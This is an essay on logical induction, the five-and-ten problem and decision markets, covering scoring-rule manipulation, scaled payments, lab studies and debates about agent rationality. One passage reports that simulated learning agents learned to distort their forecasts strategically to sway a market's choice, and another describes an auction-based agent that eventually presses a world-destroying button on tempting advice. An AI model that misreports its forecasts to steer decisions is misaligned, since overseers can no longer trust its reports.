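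Requiring the owner to sell to anyone who offers more than the original price creates a different problem. Suppose an action on day 1 leads to a coin toss on day 2 and a reward on day 3 of 15 for heads or 5 for tails. The action is worth 10 on average, so a sensible bidder pays up to 10 for the contract. A second bidder, the hyena, waits until it sees the coin on day 2. If the coin lands heads, the hyena buys the contract for slightly more than 10 and collects 15. If it lands tails, the hyena does nothing and the first bidder gets 5. The first bidder has therefore paid 10 for a contract that returns about 7.5 on average.

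Bidding less does not help much, because the hyena can then offer less too. If the first bidder pays *b*, it gets back about *b* after heads and 5 after tails, so it breaks even only when *b* is 5. The agent might then choose another action worth 6 instead. Competition among several hyenas would raise the price after heads towards 15 and solve the problem, but the auction is not guaranteed to have several.

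The essay suggests letting the first bidder's bids depend on the coin, though this means tracking many details that do not affect the average. It also suggests running a separate prediction market to supply accurate beliefs, but warns that connecting this market too closely to the auction could bring back the problem of untaken actions.

### Slow learning and ruinous advice

The theorems all describe the limit, which the auction can take a very long time to approach. If hypothesis *i* receives an allowance of 1/(*n* × *i*²) on day *n*, the first hypothesis has received a total of 1 after one day, the second after 31 days and the third after 4,550. The fourth needs about 5 million days and the fifth about 40 billion. A good hypothesis can win sooner if its rivals bid less than 1, and it can then bid from its profits instead of its allowance. A larger allowance would let good hypotheses compete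 earlier, but it would also allow more tests of bad ones.

A BRIA never entirely stops making odd choices. Suppose its options are different prices to pay for a ticket that is worth 1 if a coin lands heads. A logical inductor's price for such an unpredictable event tends to 0.5. A BRIA chooses 0.5 on almost all days, but according to Oesterheld it also chooses every other price infinitely often, because some hypothesis recommends it. Its estimates don't have to be consistent with one another in the way that probabilities must be. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a stronger criterion could give BRIAs the coherence that logical inductors have.

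Testing is also harder for an agent than for a market. A market can test an unproven trader on a tiny budget, so the trader's bets barely change prices during the test. An agent has to follow advice in full or not at all. Oesterheld gave the example of being told to exercise more. Someone who ignores this advice never finds out whether it was right.

So a BRIA has to act on tempting advice even when the advice is disastrous. Suppose a hypothesis recommends pressing a button that destroys the world and promises a reward of 1. An agent that expects less than 1 must keep testing the hypothesis or stop rejecting it, and an agent that uses the auction will eventually press the button. If every option gives a reward of 0 from then on, the agent still qualifies as a BRIA, because its estimates fall towards 0 and hypotheses that keep promising more fail their tests.

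## Decision markets with human traders

A firm choosing between solar and wind energy could open two markets. Traders would bet in one on whether solar will make a profit if the firm invests in it, and in the other on the same question for wind. The firm would then invest in whichever has the higher price. The economist Robin Hanson proposed such decision markets in 1999. The firm never learns how the rejected investment would have turned out, so Hanson suggested cancelling all bets on it.

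Cancelled bets work like the conditional contracts in logical induction and have the same weakness. If traders underprice wind, the firm invests in solar, and a trader who knew better about wind gets a refund and no profit. Human traders can also see how their bets will affect the firm's choice, and may bet against their own beliefs to change it. And a firm may take weeks to decide, so news can arrive after people have traded. A decision market can therefore give a wrong price for three different reasons:

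| Fault | What happens |
|---|---|
| Bets that never settle | The forecast for a rejected option stays wrong, even if every trader is honest |
| Selection by later information | The firm takes an option only if late news about it is good, so the price reflects only the good cases |
| Manipulation | A trader lies about one option to change the firm's choice |

These faults are easy to confuse, but they have different causes and partly different remedies.

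### A profitable lie

*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) uses the choice between solar and wind to show how a trader can profit by lying. Its market pays traders using a scoring rule, a formula that turns a forecast and the actual outcome into a payment. A scoring rule is strictly proper if only an honest forecast gives the forecaster the highest expected payment. In a market, each trader receives the score of their forecast minus the score of the previous one, so traders gain only by improving on the previous forecast.

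The example uses the quadratic score. If the true probability of a profit is *q*, a trader who moves the forecast from *p*₀ to *p*₁ earns on average:

2(*q* − *p*₀)² − 2(*q* − *p*₁)²

Suppose the market gives solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. The last trader agrees about wind but believes solar's chance is only 1/3. The firm will take the option with the higher final forecast.

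| Last trader's report | Solar | Wind | Firm invests in | Trader's expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1/3 | 2/5 | Wind | 0 |
| False about wind | 1/3 | 0 | Solar | 2/9 |

An honest trader earns nothing, because the wind forecast was already right and the market cancels the correction to the solar forecast. If the trader instead claims that wind cannot make a profit, the firm invests in solar and the trader earns 2 × (1/3)² = 2/9 for the correction. The lie costs the trader nothing because the firm never invests in wind, so the claim is never tested. The firm's chance of a profit falls from 40 to 33 per cent.

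A firm can lose far more from a false forecast than the trader who makes it gains. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues) describes a manager who wants to hire the developer more likely to finish a project on time. The market gives developer A a 60 per cent chance and developer B an 80 per cent chance. An expert believes that A's chance is 70 per cent. By raising A's forecast to 70 per cent and pushing B's below that, the expert gets A hired and can collect a reward for correcting A's forecast. Under the quadratic score, the reward is only 0.02, but hiring A instead of B lowers the project's chance of finishing on time by ten percentage points.

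Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm first described this problem in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010), which studied the rule of always taking the option with the best forecast. They showed that with a single expert, no scoring rule can make honesty about every option strictly the best policy. But some scoring rules give the expert a reason to be honest about which option is best and how likely it is to succeed.

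For example, the firm could pay 2*p* − *p*² if the chosen option succeeds and charge *p*² if it fails, where *p* is the expert's forecast for that option. If the option's true chance of success is *q*, an honest forecast earns *q*² on average, which is 0.16 for wind and 0.11 for solar. The expert therefore steers the firm to wind and reports 0.4. The expert can forecast anything below 0.4 for solar, such as 1/3 or 0.02, without changing the payment.

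With several traders, even this partial honesty fails. Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule makes honesty strictly best for every trader if the decision-maker always takes the best-priced option. Each trader earns money by correcting earlier forecasts, so a trader with a large correction to make on a poor option wants the firm to take that option. Under the payments just described, the lie about wind would still earn the last trader 1/9.

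### Giving every option a chance

In both papers, Chen and colleagues extend the impossibility result to every decision rule that lacks full support, meaning any rule that can leave some option with no chance of being chosen. Suppose two traders agree about everything except wind, which one gives a 40 per cent chance of a profit and the other 90 per cent. If the firm is certain not to take wind, both traders expect the same payment from any given report. The same report is therefore best for both, even though their honest reports would differ.

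This argument holds even if neither trader wants to manipulate the choice, because the market cannot reward the trader who is right about wind. For the same reason, the rich trader and the corrector in Garrabrant's market both break even on the 10 as long as the agent takes the 5.

Chen and colleagues also prove that full support is enough if the firm divides each payment by the probability with which it took the option. If the firm takes an option with probability *r* and would normally pay *s*, it pays *s*/*r*. The trader's expected payment is then *r* × *s*/*r* = *s*, the same as if the firm were certain to test that option. Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. If every question might be marked, and the less likely ones count for proportionally more, students have no reason to neglect any.

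Now suppose the firm takes the option with the higher forecast 99 per cent of the time and the other option 1 per cent of the time. Payments on the less favoured option are multiplied by 100. The honest trader who lowers solar's forecast from 2/3 to 1/3 faces these possibilities:

| What happens | Probability | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| The firm takes wind | 99% | 0 |
| The firm takes solar and makes a loss | 0.67% | +66.7 |
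| The firm takes solar and makes a profit | 0.33% | −66.7 |

An honest trader now earns 2/9 on average, as much as a lying trader did before. If the trader lies and claims that wind cannot make a profit, the firm will probably take solar, and the correction to solar is still worth 2/9 on average. But the firm now has a 1 per cent chance of taking wind, in which case the payment for the false claim is multiplied by 100. That claim loses 2 × (2/5)² = 0.32 on average, so the liar now expects to lose about 0.10 overall.

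To see that honesty is best, traders only need to trust that every option has some chance of being chosen and that the firm will scale the payments. They don't need to know the exact probabilities. A logical inductor that explores doesn't need this scaling, because its traders can repeat their bets until rare gains add up. A firm may face a decision only once, so a single payment has to make up for the small chance that the option is tested.

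Large payments are a serious drawback. If one unit of score is worth $1,000, the honest trader in the table might receive or owe about $66,700. At a probability of 0.1 per cent, this rises to about $667,000, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. Chen and colleagues therefore show how a firm can find the lowest probability it can afford to give each option, by dividing the largest unscaled payment it might owe on that option by its budget. With a budget of $10,000, the firm in this example would have to give solar a chance of at least 6.7 per cent, and could give the remaining probability to the option it prefers.

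The manager must also be willing to hire the slower developer if the random draw selects that option, which Chen and colleagues call "simply not credible behavior". If traders suspect that the manager will ignore the draw, the market has the same problem as one that never tests the rejected option. Full support also gives every trap some chance of being selected, as forced exploration does.

The proof of honesty also assumes that traders care only about their average payment, not about risk, and that each thinks only about their current forecast. A trader who plans ahead might mislead the others and then profit by correcting them. According to Chen and colleagues, prices still come to include all the traders' information if what they know about one option is unrelated to the other options. It is an open question whether this also holds when the information overlaps.

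### Who carries the risk

Most people who have used a market are familiar with buying shares but not with submitting probabilities for a score. Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, design shares that give traders the same expected payments as the scaled scores. A share in "solar makes a profit" pays out only if the firm takes solar and makes a profit. It then pays 1 divided by the probability with which the firm took solar. If the firm takes wind, the buyer gets no refund.

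Suppose solar has a 1 per cent chance of being selected, and a trader who thinks it has a 60 per cent chance of making a profit if selected buys a share for 0.40. By the trader's estimate, the share has a 0.6 per cent chance of paying 100, so its average payout is 0.60. But the trader also has a 99.4 per cent chance of losing the 0.40. Wang and Pfeiffer describe such a purchase as a forecast combined with a lottery ticket whose average return equals its price.

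The advantage for traders is that they can never lose more than they paid. The firm takes on the remaining risk. In one of Wang and Pfeiffer's examples, there are two options with two possible outcomes each, and every outcome starts at a price of 0.5. A trader moves the price of the first outcome to 0.88 for one option and 0.27 for the other. If the firm takes the first of these options with probability 1 per cent, the largest possible losses are:

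| Form of the market | Trader's largest loss | Firm's largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Scaled scores | 143.4 | 56.6 |
| The trader buys shares | 2.1 | 197.9 |
| The trader sells shares to the firm | 199.1 | 0.9 |

All three forms give the same forecasts and the same average payment. When traders buy shares, the firm can't know its largest loss in advance, because they may buy any number. When traders sell shares to the firm, it knows its largest loss but must make sure the traders can cover their own losses. Wang and Pfeiffer suggest that outside insurers could take on some of the risk by trading bundles of shares that leave the forecasts unchanged.

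Shares make the market easier to use, but the firm must still choose at random. The payments on shares correct for manipulation and unsettled bets only if the firm takes each option with the stated probability.

### Forecasting a proxy

*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2023) proposes avoiding random decisions by changing what traders forecast. Suppose the firm has private evidence about solar, such as the result of a small trial. Traders forecast what this evidence shows, and the firm pays them according to their accuracy. The payments then do not depend on which investment the firm makes, so it can always choose the option that looks best.

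In Wang and Pfeiffer's model, an option is either good or bad, and each person's signal about it is right two times out of three. Starting from even odds, a trader with a favourable signal about solar gives it a 2/3 chance of being good. The chance that the firm's signal is also favourable is:

2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 5/9

The trader does best by reporting 5/9. The firm can work back from this number to the trader's signal and combine that signal with its own.

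The firm needs a signal about only one option, and forecasts about the others earn nothing. This design therefore works only if traders can't tell beforehand which option the signal will concern. It still needs the kind of uncertainty that full support builds into the decision, but here the uncertainty is only about which forecast the firm will check.

Wang and Pfeiffer offer two alternatives for when the firm has no evidence of its own. In one, the firm gives an adviser a share of its profit, which gives the adviser a reason to reveal their signal, and the other traders forecast that signal. In the other, the firm asks two people for their signals and rewards them for agreeing. To stop them from always giving the same answer, the firm compares their answers over several similar tasks and penalises agreement that does not depend on their signals.

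All these designs assume that the signals are independent once one knows whether the option is good. If the firm and the traders have all read the same misleading report, the traders can forecast the firm's signal accurately and still be wrong about solar. The firm must also be honest about its signal, and the adviser or the two people whose signals it uses must not collude with the traders.

The proxies allow every scored forecast to settle, which removes the usual reason for manipulation. But a forecast of a proxy is useful only if someone knows how the proxy relates to the option's results. Wang and Pfeiffer tested their first design in a simulation with three learning agents and a firm that was also a learning program. After about five million rounds, the agents' errors had levelled off, and the firm chose as well as a Bayesian model with access to every signal. While learning, however,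 the firm chose its actions at random, with probabilities that depended on its current preferences, and it learned how the proxies related to the results by observing the results of those actions.

The same difficulty would arise in the five-and-ten problem. A human supervisor's report on the 10 could serve as a proxy, but an agent that has never taken the 10 has no results of its own to check the report against.

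### Laboratory and simulation studies

Far more has been written about the theory of decision markets than about how people behave in them. The most direct test is a doctoral thesis from Massey University, *An Experimental Analysis of Information Aggregation in Decision Markets* (ElKashef, 2023). ElKashef recruited 96 people for twelve laboratory sessions, in which they traded shares on whether an urn was Red or Blue. A Red urn held eight red balls and two blue ones, and a Blue urn held the reverse. Each trader saw one ball drawn from an urn, received 20 units of play money, and had a minute to trade.

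The first stage was an ordinary prediction market with one urn and two traders. Because each trader saw only one ball, the price could be fully accurate only if it combined what both had seen. Across 240 markets, ElKashef found these results:

| The two balls | Correct probability of a Red urn | Average final price | Average size of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both blue | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| One of each | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
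| Both red | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.11 |

Prices moved in the right direction but did not reach the extremes. Even in a market where every bet settled, prices were off by 11 to 20 percentage points on average, and that error is a baseline for judging decision markets.

In the second stage, four people traded on two urns. Two of them had each seen a ball from the first urn, and two had each seen a ball from the second. ElKashef compared three rules, with four sessions for each:

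- The experimenter revealed both urns and paid 1 for each correct share.
- The experimenter revealed only the urn with the higher price for Red, and paid 1 for each correct share in it.
- The experimenter revealed the urn with the higher price for Red with probability 75 per cent and the other with probability 25 per cent. A correct share paid 1.33 in the first case and 4 in the second.

Under the last two rules, shares in the unrevealed urn paid nothing and were not refunded. When the experimenter always revealed the higher-priced urn, this gave traders a strong reason not to trade on bad news. A trader who saw a blue ball from the second urn and bought shares in "the second urn is Blue" would lower the price of Red for that urn, making the experimenter less likely to reveal it and the shares more likely to be worthless. Under the 75/25 rule, a correct share in the lower-priced urn has a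 25 per cent chance of paying 4, so the trader can expect to profit from the bad news.

ElKashef concluded that decision markets combine private information, and that it matters whether the decision rule rewards honesty. This is evidence for the theory of full support. Always revealing the higher-priced urn leaves bets on the other urn unsettled and gives traders a reason to manipulate the choice, so the comparison bears on both problems. It does not test selection by later information, since no news arrived between trading and the choice. A 25 per cent chance is also far larger than most firms would give an option they thought inferior. The experiment doesn't show that people would respond the same way to a 1 per cent chance of a payment 100 times as large.

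ElKashef describes earlier, less encouraging results from a 2016 thesis by Eskil Forsell, who asked groups of six to forecast a quantity by trading five contracts, each covering a different range of values. Forsell's decision markets were less accurate than a prediction market, and those with a proper random rule were not significantly more accurate than those without one. This experiment also tested unsettled bets and manipulation together. ElKashef thinks Forsell's markets may have been too complicated for the participants, and used simpler contracts for that reason.

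*Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* (2017), by Florian Teschner, David Rothschild and Henner Gimpel, studied manipulation more directly. In their first online experiment, each participant traded alone with an automated market maker, and some distorted their reports to change the decision. In a second experiment, another person also traded, and manipulation did not occur. ElKashef's explanation is that the other trader made lying riskier. If so, competition may protect a market in practice even where Othman and Sandholm's theorem gives no guarantee. But each participant could change the price only once, so the experiment provides little evidence about markets with continuous trading.

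*Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2022) describes simulations in which several agents were trained under the same incentives to make forecasts for a bandit problem where hints about the options change from round to round. Each agent had only some of the hints and learned from its payments in a decision market. Wang's Massey thesis, *Decision Markets Implementations* (2023), reports that these agents did as well as a single system with access to all the hints. The result bears on unsettled bets because the market chose at random and gave every option a positive probability, so the agents could learn about every option from the rounds in which it was tested.

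Wang also ran the simulation with a market that always took the option that looked best. Three agents learned to distort their reports strategically, but their combined forecast was still accurate, which Wang calls surprising. This shows that the final price can be accurate even when individual traders manipulate their reports. However, the result comes from one simulated setting, and the theorem implies that no scoring rule can guarantee this in general.

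### The two coins

A 2025 market on Manifold, a website where people bet with play money, is an example of selection by later information. Traders bet on two coins, one with a 60 per cent chance of landing heads and the other with a 59 per cent chance, and they priced the second coin near 90 per cent.

A price this high can be reasonable if traders expect to learn more about the second coin before the owner decides which one to flip. Suppose the second coin has a 59 per cent chance of being a trick coin that always lands heads, and otherwise always lands tails. Traders will find out which kind it is before the owner decides. If it always lands heads, its price will rise to 100 per cent and the owner will flip it. If it always lands tails, its price will fall to 0 per cent, the owner will flip the first coin instead, and the market will cancel bets on the second. Bets on the second coin therefore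 count only if it always lands heads, so its correct early price is 100 per cent, although its overall chance of landing heads is 59 per cent.

The news does not have to be perfect. If traders expect a report on the coin that is right 85 per cent of the time, a favourable report will raise the chance of heads to:

(0.59 × 0.85) / (0.59 × 0.85 + 0.41 × 0.15) = 0.89

An unfavourable report will lower it to 0.20, and the owner will flip the first coin. An early price of 89 per cent would then be correct for a bet that the market cancels after bad news.

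Nobody in this example lies, and traders can lose money if they misprice the second coin. The early price correctly forecasts what will happen if the owner ends up choosing that coin, but not what would happen if they chose it now. An owner who flipped the second coin at once because its price was 90 per cent would have a 59 per cent chance of heads, instead of 60 per cent with the first coin. An owner who waits for perfect news and then follows the prices gets heads with probability 0.59 + 0.41 × 0.60, or about 84 per cent.

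Hanson replied that the bias comes from information that arrives after traders set the prices but before the owner decides. If the owner chooses using the latest prices, and has learned nothing since then that traders did not know, the choice reveals nothing new about either coin. Traders then have no reason to price the second coin above 59 per cent, so the owner flips the first.

The reply is right about the cause of the bias, but a firm may find the condition hard to meet. Managers often know things traders do not, and they may hold meetings or commission reports after seeing the prices. A firm can reduce the bias by announcing when it will decide, letting its managers trade, and acting as soon as the market closes.

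Scaled payments also remove this bias. Suppose the owner flips the coin with the higher final price 99 per cent of the time and the other coin 1 per cent of the time. With ordinary refunds, the early price of the trick coin would still be about 99 per cent, because the owner would rarely flip it after bad news. If the market divides payments by the probability of the flip, those rare cases count 100 times as much, and the early price falls to the correct value of 59 per cent. Full support therefore does not correct selection by later information without scaled payments.

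Hanson's condition does not help with bets that never settle. If a rich trader holds the price of the 60 per cent coin at 20 per cent, an owner who decides immediately will flip the other coin, and the market will refund everyone who knew the price was too low. The agent in the five-and-ten problem also acts on the day's prices without learning anything further, yet its false forecast for taking the 10 can last forever.

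## Whether an agent with such beliefs is rational

An agent that takes the 5 every day while the 10 is on offer looks irrational, even though its beliefs meet the logical induction criterion and it always takes the option that is best according to those beliefs. One could blame the rule that turns its beliefs into choices, defend the agent as doing its best with what it believes, or say that it simply wants the 5. A sceptic may also doubt that such a contrived example shows much about ordinary logical inductors.

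### Good beliefs and a bad rule

Garrabrant presented the rich trader as an obstacle for decision theory, not as a flaw in logical induction. On this view, the agent is irrational even though its beliefs are rational. The criterion is a standard for forecasts and does not guarantee that anyone who acts on them will do well.

The results on exploration support this answer. An agent that follows the threshold rule eventually takes the 10 on all but a small share of days, whichever logical inductor it uses. The other agent's beliefs meet the same standard and only its rule differs, so its rule appears to be at fault.

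But the agent is following the rule that most theories of rational choice recommend, which is to take the option with the highest expected utility. If following it halves the agent's income forever, one may doubt that the agent's beliefs were sound. The agent uses its forecast for the 10 only to choose, so a standard that permits almost any forecast for an avoided option ignores what the forecast is mainly for. The rule is also hard to replace, since forced exploration sets off traps and can teach the agent a worse habit when its reward depends on a prediction.

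### Learning and deciding as one problem

In the comments under Finnveden's *Formalising decision theory is hard* (2019), Kosoy rejected the division between beliefs and choices. Decision theorists usually assume that an agent already has a model of the world, and ask only what it should do. Kosoy objected that a type of model has no meaning without a method for learning such models. In Newcomb's problem, for example, the agent must somehow have learned that the predictor is reliable. Any reinforcement learner (a program that adjusts its behaviour to get more reward) that meets the predictor many times will learn to take one box, because doing so brings more money. In the model it learns, taking one box causes the money to appear, even if the money was physically placed there before the choice.

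Kosoy also discussed a problem called XOR blackmail. A trustworthy predictor sends an agent a letter demanding money, but only if exactly one of two things is true: the agent's house has termites, or the agent will pay. An agent that gets the letter and pays will always find that it has no termites, although paying does nothing to prevent them. Suppose that termites appear in 1 per cent of rounds and cost 1,000. Kosoy compares two partial models of the repeated problem:

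- Termites appear 1 per cent of the time, whatever the agent does. An agent that never pays then loses 10 a round on average.
- If the agent pays, no termites appear. This model leaves open whether a letter will arrive, so it guarantees only that the agent will lose no more than 1,000.

The second model is wrong about causes and no observation contradicts it, but it does no harm. An agent that can learn the first model must eventually do at least as well as that model guarantees, which means refusing to pay. The same reasoning applies to the five-and-ten problem. A model in which the 10 always brings 1 guarantees 1 a day, so an agent that can learn this model must eventually earn about 1 a day, even if it also considers pessimistic models.

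Kosoy therefore judges agents by regret, which depends on rewards and not directly on the accuracy of predictions. Prediction still matters as a means to reward, because the algorithms that Kosoy uses to prove limits on regret learn models of the world. The agent that always takes the 5 fails by this standard, even though its beliefs satisfied another test.

Demski agreed that one should not separate learning from deciding, but doubted that repeated experience covers every case. Suppose an agent expects to face only one more Newcomb-like problem. Its choice can't affect later rounds, so it takes both boxes. A predictor that foresees this leaves the large box empty, and the agent gets less than one that predictably takes one box. Demski also raised the case of an agent that cares very little about later rounds. Kosoy answered that such an agent should take both boxes, because it prefers a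 gain now to larger gains later. Demski replied that if the agent and the predictor both had time to think beforehand, a predictable one-boxer would do better even in the first round.

This disagreement does not help the agent that takes the 5, because its choice repeats every day and it loses at most 0.5 on a trial. It matters for single decisions, where an agent cannot learn from its mistakes in time and has to rely on forecasts it formed in other situations.

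### Rational by its own lights

A defender of the agent could compare it to a Bayesian learner that gives the risky arm a 5 per cent chance of being good and never tries it. That learner has a reason not to try the arm, because it has weighed the income it would lose in a trial against the chance of earning more afterwards. The agent that takes the 5 believes that taking the 10 would bring 0.02, and it can't act on information it doesn't have.

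However, Garrabrant's agent never makes that comparison. Suppose its forecast of 0.02 means that the 10 has a 2 per cent chance of always bringing 1, and otherwise always brings 0. Trying the 10 once loses 0.48 on average, but gives the agent a 2 per cent chance of gaining an extra 0.5 on every later day. That chance is worth 0.01 a day, so it makes up for the loss after 48 days. A Bayesian with the same belief would try the 10 if its discount factor were above about 0.98.

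A defender of the agent may point out that on day *n* it has its own utility, Uₙ, and so is right to ignore later days. This justifies each choice taken separately, but not the pattern of choices across days. Garrabrant's test concerns that pattern, since the test is whether the agent settles on the 10.

Even an agent that weighed later gains could get stuck if the rich trader also bet that the 10 would never bring more than 0.02. Whether the defence works then depends on where the belief came from. The bandit learner's 5 per cent might rest on evidence, such as the share of similar arms that turned out to be good, but the forecast of 0.02 in Garrabrant's market is the other traders' share of the money. If a trader who was right about the 10 held the 98 instead, the agent would take the 10 on the same evidence.

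Some Bayesians would reply that every prior is ultimately arbitrary, including the initial wealth that serves as the market's prior. But this reply makes the agent comparable to AIXI with a dogmatic prior, not to a learner that has good reason to expect little from the risky arm. A trader that had earned its wealth by forecasting other things well would at least have a record to support its view, but Garrabrant's trader is given its wealth at the start.

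Another way to test whether an agent is rational by its own lights is to ask whether it would want to change its decision rule. Garrabrant's essay describes an agent that would. A powerful predictor knows how the agent behaves but does not know a random bit, 0 or 1, that the agent sees before it chooses. If the bit is 1, the agent gets a large reward provided the predictor expects that it would have taken the 5 had the bit been 0. With Garrabrant's payoffs, two policies compare as follows:

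| Policy | Utility if the bit is 0 | Utility if the bit is 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the 10 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Take the 5 if the bit is 0 and the 10 if it is 1 | 0.005 | 0.110 | 0.0575 |

Once the agent has seen the bit, taking the 10 brings 0.005 more in either case, so it takes the 10. Before seeing the bit, it would prefer to commit to the second policy. Garrabrant calls this a failure of reflective stability, because the agent would rather have a different decision theory.

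The agent that keeps taking the 5 passes this test. It expects to get only 0.02 from taking the 10, so it would turn down an offer to rewrite its program to take the 10. Its approval of its own choice is weak evidence that it is rational, because it uses the same false forecast to make the choice and to review it.

### A preference for the 5

Ashe Vazquez Nuñez reads Garrabrant's example differently in a LessWrong sequence on logical induction that began in September 2026. The logical induction algorithm gives more weight to traders earlier in its list, and any order produces a logical inductor. Vazquez Nuñez treats the order as an inductive bias, meaning a rule about which hypotheses a reasoner explores or eliminates first, and suggests that such biases give agents something like a character or preferences. On this reading, the agent strongly prefers the 5, and a utility function that ranks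 the 10 higher does not describe it. Reordering the traders would be enough to get an agent that takes the 10.

The proposal is part of a project to describe agents, including those without an explicit utility function. Vazquez Nuñez regards goals and preferences as concepts for predicting what an agent will do. A program that only predicts, such as a language model before further training, can imitate anyone and so has no preferences that an observer could extract. It becomes more like an agent when training makes it favour some behaviours over others.

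The reading cannot be wrong as a description of what the agent does each day. Many combinations of beliefs and desires can lead to the same behaviour. For example, an agent that had no false beliefs but valued the 5 at 0.5 and the 10 at 0.02 would also take the 5 every day.

Garrabrant's agent has an explicit utility function. Its program compares the expected values of Aₙ/10, and this formula stays the same whatever the order of the traders. Reordering the traders changes the agent's forecasts, which changes its choice. If the order expressed a preference, reordering the traders would give the agent a new goal without changing the part of its program that specifies its goal.

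The two readings also predict different behaviour when circumstances change:

| Change | An agent that prefers the 5 | Garrabrant's agent |
|---|---|---|
| The deductive process begins to list, before each choice, a proof that taking the 10 brings 1 | Keeps taking the 5 | Comes to take the 10 |
| The 5 pays only 0.01 for one day, as everyone knows in advance, and then 0.5 again | Goes back to the 5 afterwards, if it ever left | Takes the 10 that day and keeps taking it |

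In the second case, the agent takes the 10 because its forecast of 0.02 is higher than the 5's forecast of 0.01. If the rich trader has bet against the 10 as usual, the trader loses its fortune that day, and the forecast for the 10 can rise to 1. One bad day for the 5 is therefore enough to correct the agent permanently. A false belief about the 10 explains this much more easily than a preference for the 5 does.

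A reviewer of the sequence worried that it recognised only revealed preferences, which an observer infers from choices. Vazquez Nuñez replied that these are the only preferences there are, if preferences are concepts for predicting actions. If such a preference caused prediction errors inside the market, a wealthy trader would push up the probability of taking the 10 and might eventually win. That check fails here because the traders who could correct the forecast for the 10 never become wealthy.

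This reading is more useful for an agent whose program contains no utility function. An observer may have no independent way to tell such an agent's fixed false belief from a desire, at least until the agent's circumstances change.

### How typical the rich trader is

Garrabrant's trader has 98 per cent of the money and spends it on one subject. When William_S asked whether this represented the real difficulty, Eisenstat answered that researchers find it hard to analyse precisely how a logical inductor develops, so they often have to consider something like the worst case, such as a hostile trader with enough money. Eisenstat expected problems found this way to correspond to real problems in superintelligent agents, but called this a difficult question.

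Part of Eisenstat's reason was "the malignancy of the universal prior", the worry that a predictor which gives some weight to every computable hypothesis will include hypotheses about worlds with intelligent inhabitants. Those inhabitants might predict accurately for a long time to gain influence, then mislead the predictor when it matters. Even a trader that starts with little money could similarly earn more through honest forecasts on other subjects, then spend it on conditional contracts about actions the agent avoids, where a false forecast loses it no money.

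The weights in the standard algorithm also distribute money very unevenly. All the copies of the first trader together can lose at most 1, those of the second 0.5, those of the third 0.25, and so on, for a total of 2. The first two traders therefore have three quarters of the money. In the simplified calculation from earlier, two pessimists at the top of the list could hold the forecast for the 10 at 0.25, even if all the other traders bet all their money on the truth. A corrector in twentieth place could lose at most about 0.000002, so its bets would barely affect the price.

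Most programs at the start of an ordinary list would probably not bet on the 10, and the forecast depends on the traders who do. Correctors could also earn money on other subjects and use it to outbid a pessimist with a modest fortune. In Garrabrant's market they cannot earn enough to do this. The pessimist never loses, the other traders start with 2, and the algorithm keeps all traders' total gains below 1, so the correctors can never have more than 3 between them. This limits the forecast for the 10 to about 0.03.

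The example proves that the criterion does not guarantee that every agent with such beliefs will choose well, but it does not show how often an ordinary inductor would lead an agent into the trap. Predicting how a particular agent will behave requires knowing its list of traders and what they have earned.

A LessWrong essay on correlations between agents' decisions gives a reason for optimism. An agent that doesn't yet know what it will do uses the same general heuristics to forecast all its options. The result of the option it takes strengthens or weakens those heuristics, which improves its forecasts for the other options too.

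In the five-and-ten problem, a trader might use the heuristic that an option pays a tenth of the number on it. Every day that the 5 pays 0.5 then supports the forecast that the 10 would pay 1. This gives the market indirect evidence about the 10 without any exploration. The table compares this trader with two others:

| Trader's heuristic | Forecast for the 5 | Forecast for the 10 | Record while the agent takes the 5 |
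|---|---|---|---|
| An option pays a tenth of its number | 0.5 | 1 | No errors |
| Every option pays 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | Off by 0.2 every day |
| The 5 pays 0.5 and the 10 pays 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.02 | No errors |

The evidence removes the second trader but cannot distinguish the first from the third, because both make the same forecasts for the 5 and so earn the same profit on each contract. The rich trader is a specialist of the third kind, with an accurate rule for the option the agent takes and a separate, false rule for the other. The evidence never tests a specialist's rule for the option not taken, so the outcome depends on how much money specialists have compared with traders who apply one rule to both options.

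Listing simpler traders first may favour general heuristics, but these include "an option that the agent has never taken pays 0.02". This heuristic fails the first time the agent takes any option, and never again if the agent keeps taking that one. If the options keep changing, it fails each time the agent has to take a new one. Shared heuristics therefore protect an agent whose options keep changing more than one that faces the same two options every day.

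The essay accepts that a heuristic may be badly wrong in any one case, and asks the reader to trust that good heuristics will generalise. It also warns that the observations that make a heuristic reliable may reveal that one option never happens, and traders can then treat that option as a special case.

### Whether a deliberating agent should predict its own choice

Garrabrant's agent computes its forecasts by dividing by the probability of each option. Some philosophers deny that an agent should assign probabilities to its own options while choosing. Wolfgang Spohn argued for this in 1977, and Isaac Levi gave the view its slogan, "deliberation crowds out prediction." In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, Rabinowicz distinguishes the weak thesis that a deliberating agent does not give any of its options a probability of 0 or 1 from the strong thesis that it gives them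 no probabilities at all.

One of Spohn's arguments starts from the idea that the odds at which people will bet reveal their probabilities. Suppose an agent expects 0.5 from taking the 5 and 0.02 from taking the 10, and someone offers it a ticket that costs 1 and pays 1.5 if the agent takes the 10. The ticket adds a net gain of 0.5, which raises the value of the 10 to 0.52, so the agent buys the ticket and takes the 10. A ticket that costs 0.6 and pays 0.9 has the same odds but adds only 0.3, so the agent refuses it and takes the 5. The agent's willingness to bet depends on the net gain rather than the odds, so no betting rate can measure its probability of taking the 10.

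Rabinowicz accepts that betting rates fail here, but concludes only that they are a poor measure of belief in such cases. Offering a bet gives the agent a new reason to act, which changes the probability the bet was meant to measure. The agent may still have had a probability before the offer.

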